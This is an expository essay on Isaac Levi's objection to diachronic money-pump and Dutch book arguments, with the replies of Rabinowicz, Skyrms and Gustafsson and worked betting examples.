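# Isaac Levi's Objection to Money Pumps and Dutch Books over Time

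## What are money pumps and Dutch books meant to prove?

In decision theory, the study of rational preference and choice, money-pump and Dutch book arguments are meant to prove that certain patterns of preference or belief are irrational. Someone making such an argument describes a series of offers that an agent with the pattern would accept one by one, and shows that the agent is then certain to lose. Frank Ramsey sketched an argument of this kind for the laws of probability in 1926. Philosophers have since used similar arguments against circular preferences and various ways of changing one's beliefs.

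Isaac Levi, a philosopher at Columbia University, rejected many of these arguments in *Money Pumps and Diachronic Books* (2002). In his abstract, he lists two claims that people have tried to defend with them. The first is that rational agents have no circular preferences, and the second is that they follow conditionalization, a rule for revising beliefs on new evidence. Levi argues that the arguments prove neither claim. He objects to arguments in which the offers arrive at different times, and his reason is easiest to see after a case where they all arrive together.

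### Several bets at once

Dutch book arguments connect beliefs to bets by treating an agent's probability for a proposition as a price. An agent that gives A a probability of 1/2 regards $10 as a fair price for a bet that pays $20 if A is true, and it will buy or sell the bet at that price. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together guarantee the agent a loss. The book is synchronic if the bookmaker offers all the bets at once, and diachronic if the bookmaker offers them at different times.

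The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz gives a synchronic example in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books* (2006). Two propositions, A and B, exclude each other. The agent gives each a probability of 1/2 but gives "A or B" only 3/4, although the laws of probability require it to be the sum of the two, which is 1. A bookmaker sells the agent a bet on A and a bet on B for $10 each, and buys from the agent a bet on "A or B" for $15. Each bet pays $20 if it wins. The agent has now paid $20 and received $15. If A or B comes true, the agent collects $20 on one bet and owes $20 on another. If neither does, no more money changes hands. The agent loses $5 in either case, which is a quarter of the stake, and would lose the same fraction of any other stake.

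The bookmaker needed only arithmetic and the agent's prices to do this. A bet on A together with a bet on B pays exactly what a bet on "A or B" pays, yet the agent values the pair at $20 and the single bet at $15. Refusing all three bets would have left the agent $5 better off than accepting them, whatever happened. Decision theorists call an option dominated if some other available option does better whatever happens. Accepting the three bets is therefore dominated, and Levi agrees that an agent who accepts them is irrational.

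### The standard money pump

Cyclic preferences go round in a circle, as when an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. (Until the betting examples return, the letters stand for things the agent can have.) Such preferences can be understandable. *Money Pumps, Diachronic and Synchronic* (Levy 2014) traces the money-pump argument to a 1955 paper by Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, which uses the example of a man choosing between academic posts. In the version in *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022), A is a full professorship at $5,000 a year, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B, and B to C, because a step up in rank is worth a slightly lower salary. But he prefers C to A, because the difference in salary is then large enough to outweigh rank.

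A money pump is a series of offers through which an agent, following its preferences, pays for something it could have kept for free. In the standard example, the agent prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B. It starts with A, and an exploiter gets it to trade A for C and then C for B. The exploiter then offers to return A in exchange for B and $1. Because the agent prefers A to B, it should be willing to pay some sum to make the trade, perhaps a tiny one, and we can suppose that $1 is little enough. After paying, the agent has what it started with, less $1, and the exploiter can begin again.

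This pump works only on an agent that considers one offer at a time. Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that a person who saw what was coming could stop the pump by rejecting an offer. The objection is serious because the argument is meant to show that the victim's preferences are irrational. Anyone, however rational, can lose money to somebody who knows more, so such a loss is not evidence of bad preferences. Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), and Gustafsson therefore both require that the victim know the exploiter's whole plan in advance.

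Edward McClennen in 1990, and Rabinowicz in 1995, worked out what such an agent would do. They used backward induction, which means predicting one's choice at the last decision first, then using that prediction to choose at each earlier one. Applied to the three offers, it goes like this:

1. At the third offer the agent would choose between B and A less $1. It prefers A less $1, so it would trade.
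2. At the second offer, then, accepting B leads on to A less $1, while refusing leaves the agent with C. It prefers C, so it would refuse.
3. At the first offer, accepting therefore leads to C and refusing leaves it with A. It prefers C, so it trades.

The agent makes one trade, ends with C, and never pays anything. Step 2 relies on the agent preferring C to A less $1, which is hard to doubt given that it prefers C to A with the dollar. Rabinowicz points out that an agent with the opposite preference would also be safe, because it would foresee that the trades would leave it with A less $1, and so would refuse the first trade and keep A. As long as a refusal ends the series, an agent that correctly predicts its own choices knows where its first trade will lead, and will make that trade only if it prefers the outcome to what it already has.

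### Offers that come back

For a time, foresight seemed to defeat the money pump. Rabinowicz had argued that it did, but in the autumn of 1997 he found a version that foresight does not stop. The only difference is that when the agent refuses, the exploiter makes the same offer again at the next stage. A persistent exploiter is one who makes later offers even if the agent refuses earlier ones.

In Rabinowicz's original, every trade costs a small fee, while Gustafsson's simplified version has a single payment at the end of the chain. The agent gets three offers in all, and the chain of trades is the same as before: C for A, then B for C, then A less $1 for B. Since a refused offer is made again, the agent's final holding depends only on how many trades it makes. It ends with A after no trades, C after one, B after two, and A less $1 after three.

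The table lists every situation the agent could face, starting from the last offer, as backward induction does. The two columns on the right show what the agent would end up holding, given how it would choose later.

| Offer | Agent holds | Exploiter offers | Final holding if it accepts | Final holding if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | B | A less $1 | A less $1 | B |
| Third | C | B | B | C |
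| Third | A | C | C | A |
| Second | C | B | A less $1 | B |
| Second | A | C | B | C |
| First | A | C | A less $1 | B |

In each row the agent prefers the outcome of accepting. In the last row, refusing the first offer no longer means keeping A, because the agent predicts that it would then accept the other two and finish with B. It prefers A less $1 to B, so it accepts all three offers in turn and ends up paying $1 for what it started with.

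In this set-up, refusing an offer only reduces the total number of trades by one, and each extra trade moves the agent to something it prefers to what it had before. Rabinowicz's general proof relies on the same reasoning. Suppose the agent will accept every later offer, whatever it does now. Then it is choosing between some number of trades and one more, and it always prefers one more. The result holds for a cycle of any length and for any number of rounds, provided that the fees never grow large enough to reverse a preference.

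The agent in this pump is never fooled. It knows that three refusals would leave it with A and its dollar, but it also knows that it will not refuse three times, and no choice it can make at the first offer will make it do so. Levi's objection depends on this, because he counts an option as available only if the agent can bring it about by its present choice; being able to reach it through a series of choices at different times is not enough. McClennen's solution is resolute choice, which means following a plan adopted earlier even where one would otherwise now choose differently. A resolute agent might plan to trade twice and stop at B, and then actually stop.

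Another, more technical worry is that several rows of the table describe situations the agent reaches only by acting irrationally, such as by refusing the first offer. An agent that had just acted irrationally might well doubt that it would act rationally next, and it would then lose its grounds for the prediction "I would accept the other two". For this reason, Gustafsson prefers the Upfront Money Pump, in which the agent is asked for the payment at the first offer.

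### A Dutch book spread over time

The diachronic Dutch book has the same history. It began as an exploitation scheme, met an objection from foresight, and was repaired using persistence. It is meant to establish Reflection, the principle that one's present probabilities should agree with what one expects one's future probabilities to be. For example, if I suppose that tomorrow I will give A a probability of at most 1/2, then on that supposition I should give A at most 1/2 today.

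Now suppose an agent has reason to fear being brainwashed into undue scepticism about A. Let E be the proposition that its later probability for A will be at most 1/2. The agent gives E a probability of 1/5. But it does not trust the opinion it would then hold, so its present probability for A given E is 3/4. That violates Reflection. Bas van Fraassen showed in 1984 how a bookmaker can profit from such a violation, and Rabinowicz gives an example with these numbers, adapted from David Christensen.

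Today the bookmaker sells the agent two bets. The first costs $1 and returns $5 if E is true, which is fair at a probability of 1/5. The second is a bet on A conditional on E. It costs $15, returns $20 if both E and A are true, and is refunded if E is false, which is fair at a probability of 3/4 for A given E. Later, if E is true, the bookmaker offers the agent $10 for a bet that pays the bookmaker $20 if A is true. The agent sells because it now gives A a probability of at most 1/2, which makes $10 a fair price or better.

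| What happens | Bet on E | Bet on A conditional on E | Bet on A, sold later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E true, A true | +$4 | +$5 | −$10 | −$1 |
| E true, A false | +$4 | −$15 | +$10 | −$1 |
| E false | −$1 | refunded | no offer | −$1 |

If E is true, the agent has in effect bought a bet on A for $15 and sold it back for $10, and the $4 it wins on E does not cover the $5 loss. If E is false, it loses only its $1 on E.

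An agent that knows all this in advance seems able to protect itself easily by refusing the two early bets. Patrick Maher made this argument in 1992, partly inspired by an earlier paper of Levi's. In *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*, Skyrms (1993) questioned the assumption that the bookmaker leaves if the agent declines to bet today. In his version, the bookmaker makes the last offer regardless and pays the agent a small reward for each bet it accepts.

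With the numbers above, suppose the agent refuses both early bets. If E then turns out true, it will still sell for $10 a bet on A that it now considers worth $15 in that case. That is a loss of $5 with probability 1/5, so refusing today has an expected loss of $1. Accepting today has a certain loss of $1. The expected losses are equal, so the small rewards break the tie. If each accepted bet earns 10 cents, the early bets bring in 20 cents that the agent would not otherwise get. The agent therefore knowingly accepts a sure loss, which comes to 70 cents if E is true and 80 cents if it is false.

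Rabinowicz adds that the agent can reach this point without backward induction, as long as it believes that what it does today will change neither the later offer nor its own response. Skyrms says of the agent, "Deciding now not to bet ever is not an option." He also checks that the bookmaker would have reason to return with the later offer. A bookmaker that began with the agent's probabilities and revised them sensibly would still value the bet on A at $15 after E came true, so it would gladly come back and buy the bet for $10.

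### Reflection and conditionalization

Skyrms designed his persistent bookmaker for use against an agent that violates conditionalization. Rabinowicz put the same device into the Reflection example. The distinction between conditionalization and Reflection matters here because Levi's abstract mentions only the first.

Conditionalization is the rule that on learning E, one's new probability for A should equal one's old probability for A given E. It governs the change from old beliefs to new ones, while Reflection applies at a single moment and requires one's current beliefs to fit with what one expects to believe later.

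The bets can still be identical. Let E be an ordinary piece of evidence, such as the result of a medical test, with a probability of 1/5, and let the agent's probability for A given E be 3/4 as before. Suppose its rule is to move to 1/2 on learning E, instead of the 3/4 that conditionalization requires. The three bets from the last example again cost it $1 whatever happens. The loss is the gap between the two probabilities times the probability of E times the stake, or 1/4 × 1/5 × $20. David Lewis found this argument, and Paul Teller first published it in 1973.

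Short statements of the Dutch book argument for conditionalization tend to hide its limits. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains, the bookmaker can plan the bets only if the agent is committed beforehand to a particular deviation from the rule and is sure to learn whether E is true. The bookmaker cannot plan bets against an agent that has no rule and makes up its mind when the evidence comes in.

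Reflection has a much worse reputation. Christensen imagines someone who has swallowed a drug that will, in an hour, make him confident that he can fly. Obeying Reflection would mean letting that future confidence guide him now, which would be absurd. William Talbott gives a milder example. A woman who had spaghetti last night knows that in a year she will have forgotten, and will put the chance that she ate it that evening at about one in ten. This gives her no reason to be less sure today. If being open to a diachronic Dutch book proved a person irrational, both of these people would be irrational, and many philosophers have taken this as a sign that something is wrong with diachronic arguments in general.

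Others try to save the argument for conditionalization by separating it from the one for Reflection. Rescorla (2023), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, observes that a bookmaker who exploits a violation of Reflection has to know the agent's later probability, since the last offer depends on it. But people can misjudge one another's opinions, and their own. Suppose that in the brainwashing example E and A are both true, but the bookmaker wrongly thinks E is false and makes no further offer. The agent then keeps its $4 and its $5 and ends up $9 ahead, so the loss was not certain. When an agent violates conditionalization, the last bet depends on the evidence instead, and Rescorla finds that the loss is still certain without assuming that the bookmaker knows the agent's later probability. He leaves open whether that loss proves anything about rationality.

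### From a sure loss to irrationality

Rabinowicz splits the traditional position into the claim that an exploiter can pump an agent with cyclic preferences and the claim that this vulnerability shows the preferences to be irrational. Defenders of money pump and Dutch book arguments are not predicting that anyone will go bankrupt. Most people never meet a persistent exploiter, and anyone who did could often decline to play. Rabinowicz accepts the first claim but doubts the second, and Skyrms likewise denies that rationality requires an agent to avoid Dutch books at all costs.

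Defenders of the laws of probability usually justify the second claim by treating the loss as a symptom of a self-defeating way of evaluating bets. The agent in the first example priced the same prospect at both $20 and $15, and would have had that fault even without a bookmaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this reading as close to Ramsey's own. It applies the reading more tentatively to conditionalization, where the agent sets the two prices at different times.

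For preferences, Gustafsson makes two assumptions. The first is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what one could have kept for free. The second is that if certain preferences would force an agent to break a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, however unlikely, then those preferences are irrational in every situation, since whether an agent is rational should not depend on its luck in whom it meets. Together with a working pump, these assumptions imply that cyclic preferences are irrational. Gustafsson also builds pumps against other patterns, including incomplete preferences, in which, for some pairs of options, the agent neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. Much then depends on what "could have kept" means for an agent that would have had to refuse on three separate occasions to keep A.

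## Why does Levi say that a sure loss over time does not show irrationality?

Levi accepts that persistent exploiters can do what Rabinowicz and Skyrms describe, but he denies that their victims have made an irrational choice. In the passages of his 2002 paper that Rabinowicz quotes, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. To convict an agent of irrationality by this route, one must show that it chose a dominated option.
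2. An option is available only if the agent can bring it about by its present choice.
3. At the first offer, the agent cannot yet make its later choices. It can only predict them.
4. Refusing every offer is therefore not an available option, although it would have left the agent better off.
5. None of the options that the agent does have dominates the one it takes.
6. So the agent never chooses a dominated option, and its loss does not show that it is irrational.

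Levi assumes that the agent can predict its future choices but cannot control them. "He can only predict what he will do," Levi writes of the agent at the first offer. Without that prediction, the agent in the money pump would not know where the first trade leads and would have no particular reason to make it.

*Prediction and Decision* (2026) argues that predictions and decisions differ in what they are based on. Someone who decides to do something also forms a view of their own future, but they base it on reasons for acting and not on evidence about what is likely. The paper imagines a volunteer with a brain implant that lets neuroscientists steer the volunteer's behaviour. If the neuroscientists announce that they will send the volunteer for a walk at lunchtime, the volunteer can confidently predict the walk without having decided to take it. Levi's agent is in a milder version of this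 position. Its later trades will be its own choices, but it has not made them yet, and for now it can only plan around them.

The agent in these examples cannot settle today what it will do tomorrow, as people do. It will face tomorrow's offer with the preferences or probabilities it has then, and no resolution it makes today will stop it from accepting. Rabinowicz confirms that he and Skyrms both built this limitation into their cases. He did so to make the exploitation unavoidable, which he thought made the case more worrying. Levi thinks that, because of this limitation, the loss does not show that the agent is irrational.

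### What the agent can choose

The repeated-offers pump has three offers with two possible answers each, which makes eight possible courses of action. But at the first offer the agent controls only its first answer, so it can choose only between the two outcomes it foresees, A less $1 and B. As it goes on trading, it faces the same two outcomes at each of the next two offers and picks the one it prefers, without ever having the option of keeping both A and the dollar.

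In the Dutch book, refusing both early bets has an expected value of −$1 before any rewards. If the bookmaker pays a reward of d dollars for each accepted bet, an agent who refuses both early bets still has a 1/5 probability of collecting d on the last one, so the expected value of refusing is −1 + d/5. The early bets are fair by the agent's present probabilities, so accepting both adds only the two rewards, which gives −1 + 2d + d/5. If d is 10 cents, the expected value is −$0.98 for refusing both and −$0.78 for accepting both.

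The agent can also accept just one of the early bets. The table shows the results of all four answers, assuming the agent sells the last bet if E is true. The final row shows the course that Levi says the agent cannot choose today.

| Answer today | E and A true (probability 3/20) | E true, A false (1/20) | E false (4/5) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | −$9.90 | +$10.10 | $0 | −$0.98 |
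| Accept only the bet on E | −$5.80 | +$14.20 | −$0.90 | −$0.88 |
| Accept only the conditional bet | −$4.80 | −$4.80 | +$0.10 | −$0.88 |
| Accept both | −$0.70 | −$0.70 | −$0.80 | −$0.78 |
| Refuse both, and refuse later too | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The option in the last row beats "accept both" in every column, so accepting both would be dominated if that option were available. None of the other options dominates accepting both, because each does worse if E and A are true. Step 5 of Levi's argument is therefore correct for this case.

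Levi also says that the agent in Skyrms's scenario ends up worse off than it started, however it chooses. This is true of the expected values but not of every outcome. If the agent refuses both bets, it has an 80% chance of losing nothing and a 5% chance of gaining $10.10. Only accepting both makes a loss certain. The mistake doesn't affect Levi's argument, which requires only that there be no dominating option. His position is also supported by a comparison with buying insurance, which nobody thinks irrational even though it means accepting a small certain loss to avoid the risk of a larger one. The agent's case is unusual because the risk it insures against is its own future conduct.

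### Bets at one time and taxes over time

Levi applies the same test to synchronic Dutch books, asking what else the agent could have done at the time. Here the agent fails the test, because it could have refused all the bets in one choice. So Levi does not hold that a sure loss is harmless in itself.

His verdict therefore depends on what the agent happens to be able to control. Suppose the agent in the money pump could sign a binding instruction at the outset to refuse every offer. It could then choose to keep A, and if it ended up paying, it would have passed over a dominating option. Rabinowicz's 2006 reply starts with an agent that could settle the whole series at the outset but does not.

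When an agent lacks such control, Levi describes its loss as a tax on its preferences. An agent without cyclic preferences would avoid the tax, but taxing a preference does not make it irrational. A tax on wine makes liking wine more expensive, and a drinker might even be glad to lose the taste, but the tax does not show that there was anything wrong with the taste. Levi compares changing one's preferences to escape the tax to the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are not worth having, and asks, "Why should we mandate sour grapes?" He doubts that there is any general answer to whether such a change is a good idea, and he denies that minimal rationality requires it.

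The comparison is somewhat too favorable to the agent, because a wine drinker gets wine for the money, while the pumped agent gets back exactly what it had before. Defenders of money pumps will say that this makes the payment look foolish. But they are again comparing the payment with keeping A for free, so the disagreement is still about whether the agent could have chosen that.

### The reply that Skyrms closed off

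Levi had answered diachronic Dutch books differently in *The Demons of Decision* (1987), where he argued that the agent can refuse the first bets. Rabinowicz explains that this was a reasonable answer at the time, because neither van Fraassen's published argument for Reflection nor the well-known version of Lewis's argument for conditionalization included the stipulation that the bookmaker would come back after a refusal.

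In 1987 Levi said that a sensible agent would not lose the money. Skyrms took this escape away in 1993 by having the bookmaker return regardless, so Levi needed a reply that did not depend on escaping. In 2002 he granted that the agent will lose the money but denied that this is evidence that the agent is irrational. This reply is harder to defeat with a cleverer scheme, because closing off more of the agent's ways out leaves fewer options that could dominate what it does.

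### Cycles in choice and cycles in preference

Levi still thinks cyclic preferences are irrational, but for a reason that involves no exploiter or series of offers. Suppose that someone's preferences among A, B and C are cyclic, all things considered, and that they have to choose one of the three. Whichever they pick, they prefer one of the others, so no option is acceptable. Levi holds that rational choice requires at least one acceptable option.

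Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, disagrees. He says that one of the three options might still be worth choosing, even though the person would choose another over it if offered only those two, and he calls such a cycle benign. The disagreement depends partly on what a preference is. Rabinowicz defines it by what the person would choose from a pair, which leaves open what they would choose from three. If a preference is instead a judgment based on all the reasons, Levi's position is more natural, since it is hard to see how a person could be right to choose one option when they judge another available option to be better.

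Levi's more distinctive claim is that choices can be cyclic even when preferences are not. In *Hard Choices* (1986), he argues that people must often choose before they have worked out how to balance their values, and that a rational act need not be the best one. Such an agent has several rankings of its options that it has not ruled out. An option is a candidate for choice if it is best on at least one of these rankings.

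In the earlier example of the academic posts, salary rises from A to C as rank falls. A candidate might care about both and not have decided how to weigh them. In any pair, one post is better for rank and the other for pay, so either is a permissible choice. The candidate might choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. These choices form a circle, but the candidate's preferences are incomplete rather than cyclic, because all things considered the candidate has no preference between any two of the posts.

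An exploiter who sees only the agent's choices may still be able to run the pump. Rabinowicz and Levi agree that the pump exploits how the agent chooses between pairs of options. If the candidate had to choose once from A, B, C and A less $1, then A less $1 would not be eligible, because A offers the same post for a dollar more. This gives Levi a further reason to resist the pump. He already rejects cyclic preferences, but he wants to defend people with unresolved values, and some of them would also count as irrational if being open to exploitation proved irrationality.

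### Can you predict what you are deciding?

Levi also holds the more radical view that people should not assign probabilities to which option they will choose while they are still deciding. The slogan for this view is "deliberation crowds out prediction." It sounds so much like the 2002 objection that readers could easily confuse the two.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that a person choosing between options must regard each option as seriously possible, and so cannot be certain of not taking it. The strong thesis is that the person should not assign any probabilities to the options. He reaches the strong thesis through an argument about bets.

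Suppose a diner prefers red wine to white and is about to order. Someone offers a bet that pays $20 if the diner orders red. The diner can order either wine, with or without the bet, and so has four options. If the bet costs $19, a diner who takes it and orders red gets the preferred wine and a $1 profit. The same reasoning applies at any price below $20, so the diner's betting rate for "I will order red" is 1.

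If betting rates measure probabilities, then the diner is certain to order red. By the weak thesis, white is then no longer an option. The same would happen whenever one option is better than the rest. The only options left would be those that a theory of rational choice recommends, so the theory would never rule anything out. To avoid this, Levi gives up probabilities for the diner's own choices.

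In 2002 Rabinowicz objected, in a passage Levi quotes, that being prepared to do two things together does not imply being prepared to do one of them alone. The diner would pay $19 for the bet combined with ordering red. But anyone who doubted that they would order red might well refuse to pay that much for the bet alone, and their probability should be measured by the price of the bet alone. Levi replies that his example leaves no room for such doubt, because the diner can simply take the bet and order red. A bet considered "on its own" belongs to a situation in which the person is not deciding what to do, and Levi is happy to allow probabilities there.

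This reply saves the example but somewhat weakens the argument. If the diner can win the bet at will, the price they would pay reflects that power, and it is unclear why it should measure how likely they thought red was. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, makes the point with another bet. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he might lie awake until five in the morning. A bet that affects what happens is a poor measure of what the person believed without it. Hájek adds that Levi himself had stopped equating probabilities with betting rates when he said that the victim of a diachronic Dutch book would refuse bets they consider fair.

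Hájek also doubts that rationality makes people certain of what they will choose. A diner may be sure of choosing rationally and still not know which wine that will be, because deliberation is how they work it out. An ideal reasoner who saw the answer at once would have nothing to deliberate about. Real people also have good reason to be less than certain of their own rationality. Hájek then draws on James Joyce, another critic of Levi, to argue that people can have opinions about what they will choose. Their own will is evidence that nobody else has, and it can override whatever outsiders know about their habits. It would be strange if the person with the best evidence were the only one who could not have an opinion about the choice.

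Levi grants that a person can coherently give probabilities to their own options, but he calls such probabilities a "useless epiphenomenon" in deliberation, because the person cannot use them to work out which option is best. This fits his practice of judging probabilities by their use in guiding choice and inquiry. Seidenfeld's *A retrospective on Isaac Levi* places him squarely in the tradition of American pragmatism.

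The philosopher Huw Price has moved towards a similar position. In a 2015 talk that Hájek describes, Price suggested that a person who is deliberating may have probabilities for their own choices, but that these are muted and do not guide the decision. Hájek compares this to pressing the clutch in a car, and sees it as a retreat from the original thesis. He also points to theories in which the probabilities do guide the decision. In Skyrms's theory, for example, a person starts with a probability for each option, calculates how good each looks, and shifts probability towards the better ones until the probabilities settle. If this is a reasonable model of deliberation, the probabilities have a use, and Levi's thesis is reduced to the sensible point that predicting one's choice cannot replace making it.

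### Whether the objection to money pumps needs the thesis

The thesis applies only to the choice an agent is making now. Levi lets the agent assign probabilities to actions that are not currently up to it, which at the first offer include its later trades. He can therefore let the agent use backward induction without contradicting himself.

The pumped agent can predict its later choices despite a difficulty that Hájek raises. Suppose that he is choosing between pizza and Chinese food, and believes that next Tuesday he will choose the same way as tonight. Any probability for next Tuesday's choice would then give him one for tonight's, so Levi's thesis forbids both. The pumped agent's later choices are not tied to its first in this way. It expects to accept the later offers whatever it does now, so predicting this gives it no probability for its first choice. On Levi's view, it still cannot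 have a probability for ending up with A less $1, since that depends on the choice it is now making.

The objection would also hold if the thesis were false. Suppose Hájek is right and the agent gives a probability of 9/10 to accepting the first offer. Accepting still leads to A less $1 and refusing to B, so the agent still cannot keep A by answering one offer.

Decision theorists often treat a series of decisions as equivalent to a single choice, made at the start, between complete plans. On that assumption, "refuse everything" is an option at the first offer, and an agent who is money-pumped does not choose it. Peter Hammond has used the assumption to argue that rational agents must have a complete ranking of their options, which Levi denies in his account of unresolved conflict. Levi says, as he had argued in 1991, that the crowding-out thesis rules the assumption out. Presumably, he thinks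 a person cannot treat tomorrow's choice both as something to decide now and as something to predict. But one can reject the assumption without the thesis, because choosing a plan today is not the same as carrying it out tomorrow.

The objection rests on control, and would be much weaker if it rested on prediction. Katie Steele, in a passage that Rabinowicz quotes, summarises a similar view of Seidenfeld's as holding that the better course is not feasible because the agent predicts that it would not make the choices required. But a prediction alone does not make an option unavailable. As Hájek observes, someone who is certain to order the red wine can still order the white. If certainty were enough, people could excuse any bad choice by being sure in advance that they would make it.

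## How do Rabinowicz and Gustafsson answer Levi?

Rabinowicz begins his 2006 reply by conceding that Levi is right about the case as he and Skyrms described it. He then changes the case so that the agent could make a binding decision about the whole series at the outset, but instead deals with each offer as it comes. Its preferences are still cyclic, so it makes the same trades and pays $1 to end up with A. But it could now have kept both A and the dollar by a single choice, so by Levi's own test it passed over an available option that dominated what it did.

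Rabinowicz argues that the victim of a synchronic Dutch book is in the same position. Anyone who could do the arithmetic and looked at the three bets in the earlier example together would refuse them. The agent loses $5 only because it considers separately whether each bet is fairly priced. In both cases the agent could choose a better option but does not consider it, so Levi cannot accept one argument and reject the other merely because one involves choices made over time.

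Rabinowicz calls such an agent "disunified", meaning that it makes its decisions separately, not that it has a divided personality. He concludes that money pumps and Dutch books of both kinds support only conditional advice: an agent that is going to decide piecemeal should avoid cyclic preferences and obey the laws of probability. This advice matters more when the offers come at different times, because settling everything in advance is then often difficult or impossible. Rabinowicz finds the synchronic arguments less compelling than the diachronic ones, whereas Levi thought that only the synchronic ones worked.

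An example from Adam Elga, which Rabinowicz discusses in his 2014 paper, shows how strange it is to decide separately about simultaneous offers. A bookmaker offers a bet on heads and a bet on tails on the same coin toss. Each costs $10 and pays $25, so anyone who takes both gains $5 for certain. The agent's probability for heads is imprecise, covering the range from 0.2 to 0.8, and it judges a bet by the lowest expected value in that range. For either bet alone this is 0.2 × $25 − $10, or −$5. If the bets are offered one after the other, an agent with foresight takes both, because it sees that the second will turn the first into a sure profit. If they are offered together and the agent considers each while ignoring the other, it refuses both.

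### Is the fault in the preferences or in the deciding?

The agent in the changed case loses money because its preferences are cyclic and it decides on the offers one at a time. With the same preferences, it would not choose A less $1 if it settled the whole series at once, since it could have A for nothing. An agent that ranked A, B and C in a consistent order could take the offers one at a time without losing anything. We therefore cannot tell from the pump alone which of the two causes is to blame.

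Levi blamed the practice of deciding on each offer separately. Olsson published Levi's answer alongside Rabinowicz's paper in *Knowledge and Inquiry* (2006), a collection of essays on Levi's work. In a passage that Rabinowicz later quoted, Levi says that an agent who could choose the whole path but considers only one offer at a time is deliberating irrationally, and that "such disunity is to be avoided." He says this is so even if the options the agent ignores are no better than the one it picks, and whether the offers come together or in sequence.

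This answer protects Levi's view of money pumps but weakens his view of synchronic Dutch books. If the agent's mistake is to consider the three bets separately, its loss is no longer evidence against its probabilities. One could still object to the probabilities because they imply two prices for the same prospect. Rabinowicz replies that the value of a package need not be the sum of the values of its parts. A knife is more useful than a fork, yet a knife and a fork are more useful than two knives. Similarly, the agent might value each bet at $10 and the pair at only $15. The comparison is less convincing for small sums of money, because winning one bet hardly changes what another $20 is worth.

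Rabinowicz also thinks Levi asks too much, since nobody considers every option they have. He proposes two weaker requirements. The options an agent considers should cover everything it might do, and an agent that considers a dominated option should also consider at least one available option that dominates it. The piecemeal agent meets both requirements. It considers only whether to accept the current offer, so it never considers "accept everything" and need not consider "refuse everything". Refusing everything does not dominate accepting a single bet, because that bet might win.

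This is too lenient on the agent. It passes the second test only because it never considers the total, and doing so would have been enough to save its money. Levi's demand may be too strong as a general rule, but it seems reasonable for an agent that knows the whole scheme and has only three offers to consider.

Rabinowicz's reply does not refute Levi's verdict on the original case, where the agent must decide piecemeal. He even adopts Levi's talk of taxes and agrees that it would be unreasonable to avoid the tax no matter what, particularly if that meant following Reflection when one had good reason to distrust one's future opinions.

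### A pump that begins with the payment

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) present the Upfront Money Pump in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. The agent holds A and again prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The exploiter first offers the agent A less $1 in exchange for A, which means asking for a dollar. If the agent refuses, the exploiter offers B in exchange for A, and if the agent refuses again, C in exchange for A. The offers end once the agent accepts one. The table works backwards from the last offer.

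| Offer | Result of accepting | Result of refusing | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | C | A | Accepts C |
| Second | B | C | Accepts B |
| First | A less $1 | B | Accepts A less $1 |

The agent pays at once, and the later offers never come. This design removes the worry about whether the agent would still trust itself after an irrational choice. It need only stay rational, and expect to stay rational, for as long as it has made no mistake. The proof is by contradiction:

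1. Suppose the agent could rationally refuse the first offer. It would then reach the second offer without having made a mistake, so it would still be rational and would still trust itself.
2. Suppose it could rationally refuse the second offer too. It would then be rational at the third offer and would take C, and at the second offer it could predict this.
3. Refusing the second offer would therefore get it C, while accepting would get it B, which it prefers. So it could not rationally refuse the second offer, and the supposition in step 2 is false.
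4. The agent would therefore accept B at the second offer, and at the first offer it could predict this.
5. Refusing the first offer would therefore get it B, while accepting gets it A less $1, which it prefers. So it cannot rationally refuse the first offer, which contradicts step 1.

The same proof does not work for the pump with repeated offers. Two more choices follow if the agent accepts the first offer, so showing that refusing it is a mistake requires predicting those choices. If accepting were itself irrational, the agent might act irrationally again, and the prediction would fail. In the Upfront Money Pump, no choices follow the first acceptance, so the proof does not require a prediction.

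Gustafsson and Rabinowicz also describe a ruinous version. The first offer is A at a cost of $1,000,000.02, the next is B for a cent less, then C for another cent less, and so on through the cycle until the cost reaches zero. If the agent is always willing to pay one more cent for the option it prefers, it accepts the first offer and loses over a million dollars.

None of this answers Levi, because his objection never depended on doubts about the agent's future rationality. However much the agent trusts itself, at the first offer it can only pay the dollar, or refuse and end up with B. To keep A, it would have to refuse three times. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz leave open, in a note, whether being exploitable shows that an agent is irrational.

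### Blaming the preferences instead of the choice

Gustafsson takes up that question in his book. He considers the objection that the agent cannot secure A at the first offer because it cannot make its later choices at that point. He cites Sobel, Seidenfeld and Lara Buchak for this objection but does not mention Levi there. *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto* (Gustafsson 2021), an article about how to distribute well-being under risk, lists Levi's 2002 paper among the sources of the same objection and gives much the same answer.

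Gustafsson, who credits Katie Steele with this answer, says the argument is aimed at the agent's preferences, not its first choice. He agrees that the first choice seems rational given those preferences, but they are why the agent cannot secure A. Nothing outside the agent prevents it from refusing three times. If it reached the third offer, it could keep A by refusing once more, and it would take C only because it prefers C.

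Gustafsson relies mainly on what he calls the Principle of Unexploitability to argue that the agent's loss shows irrationality, since he does not try to show that the agent chose a dominated option. Suppose an agent knows what offers are coming and has two plans available. One is the only available plan that amounts to walking away from the exploiter, and the other leaves the agent with the same thing minus a payment. The principle says that a rational agent does not follow the second plan. A plan is available if the agent can follow it intentionally, which means carrying it out while intending, at each step, to carry out the rest.

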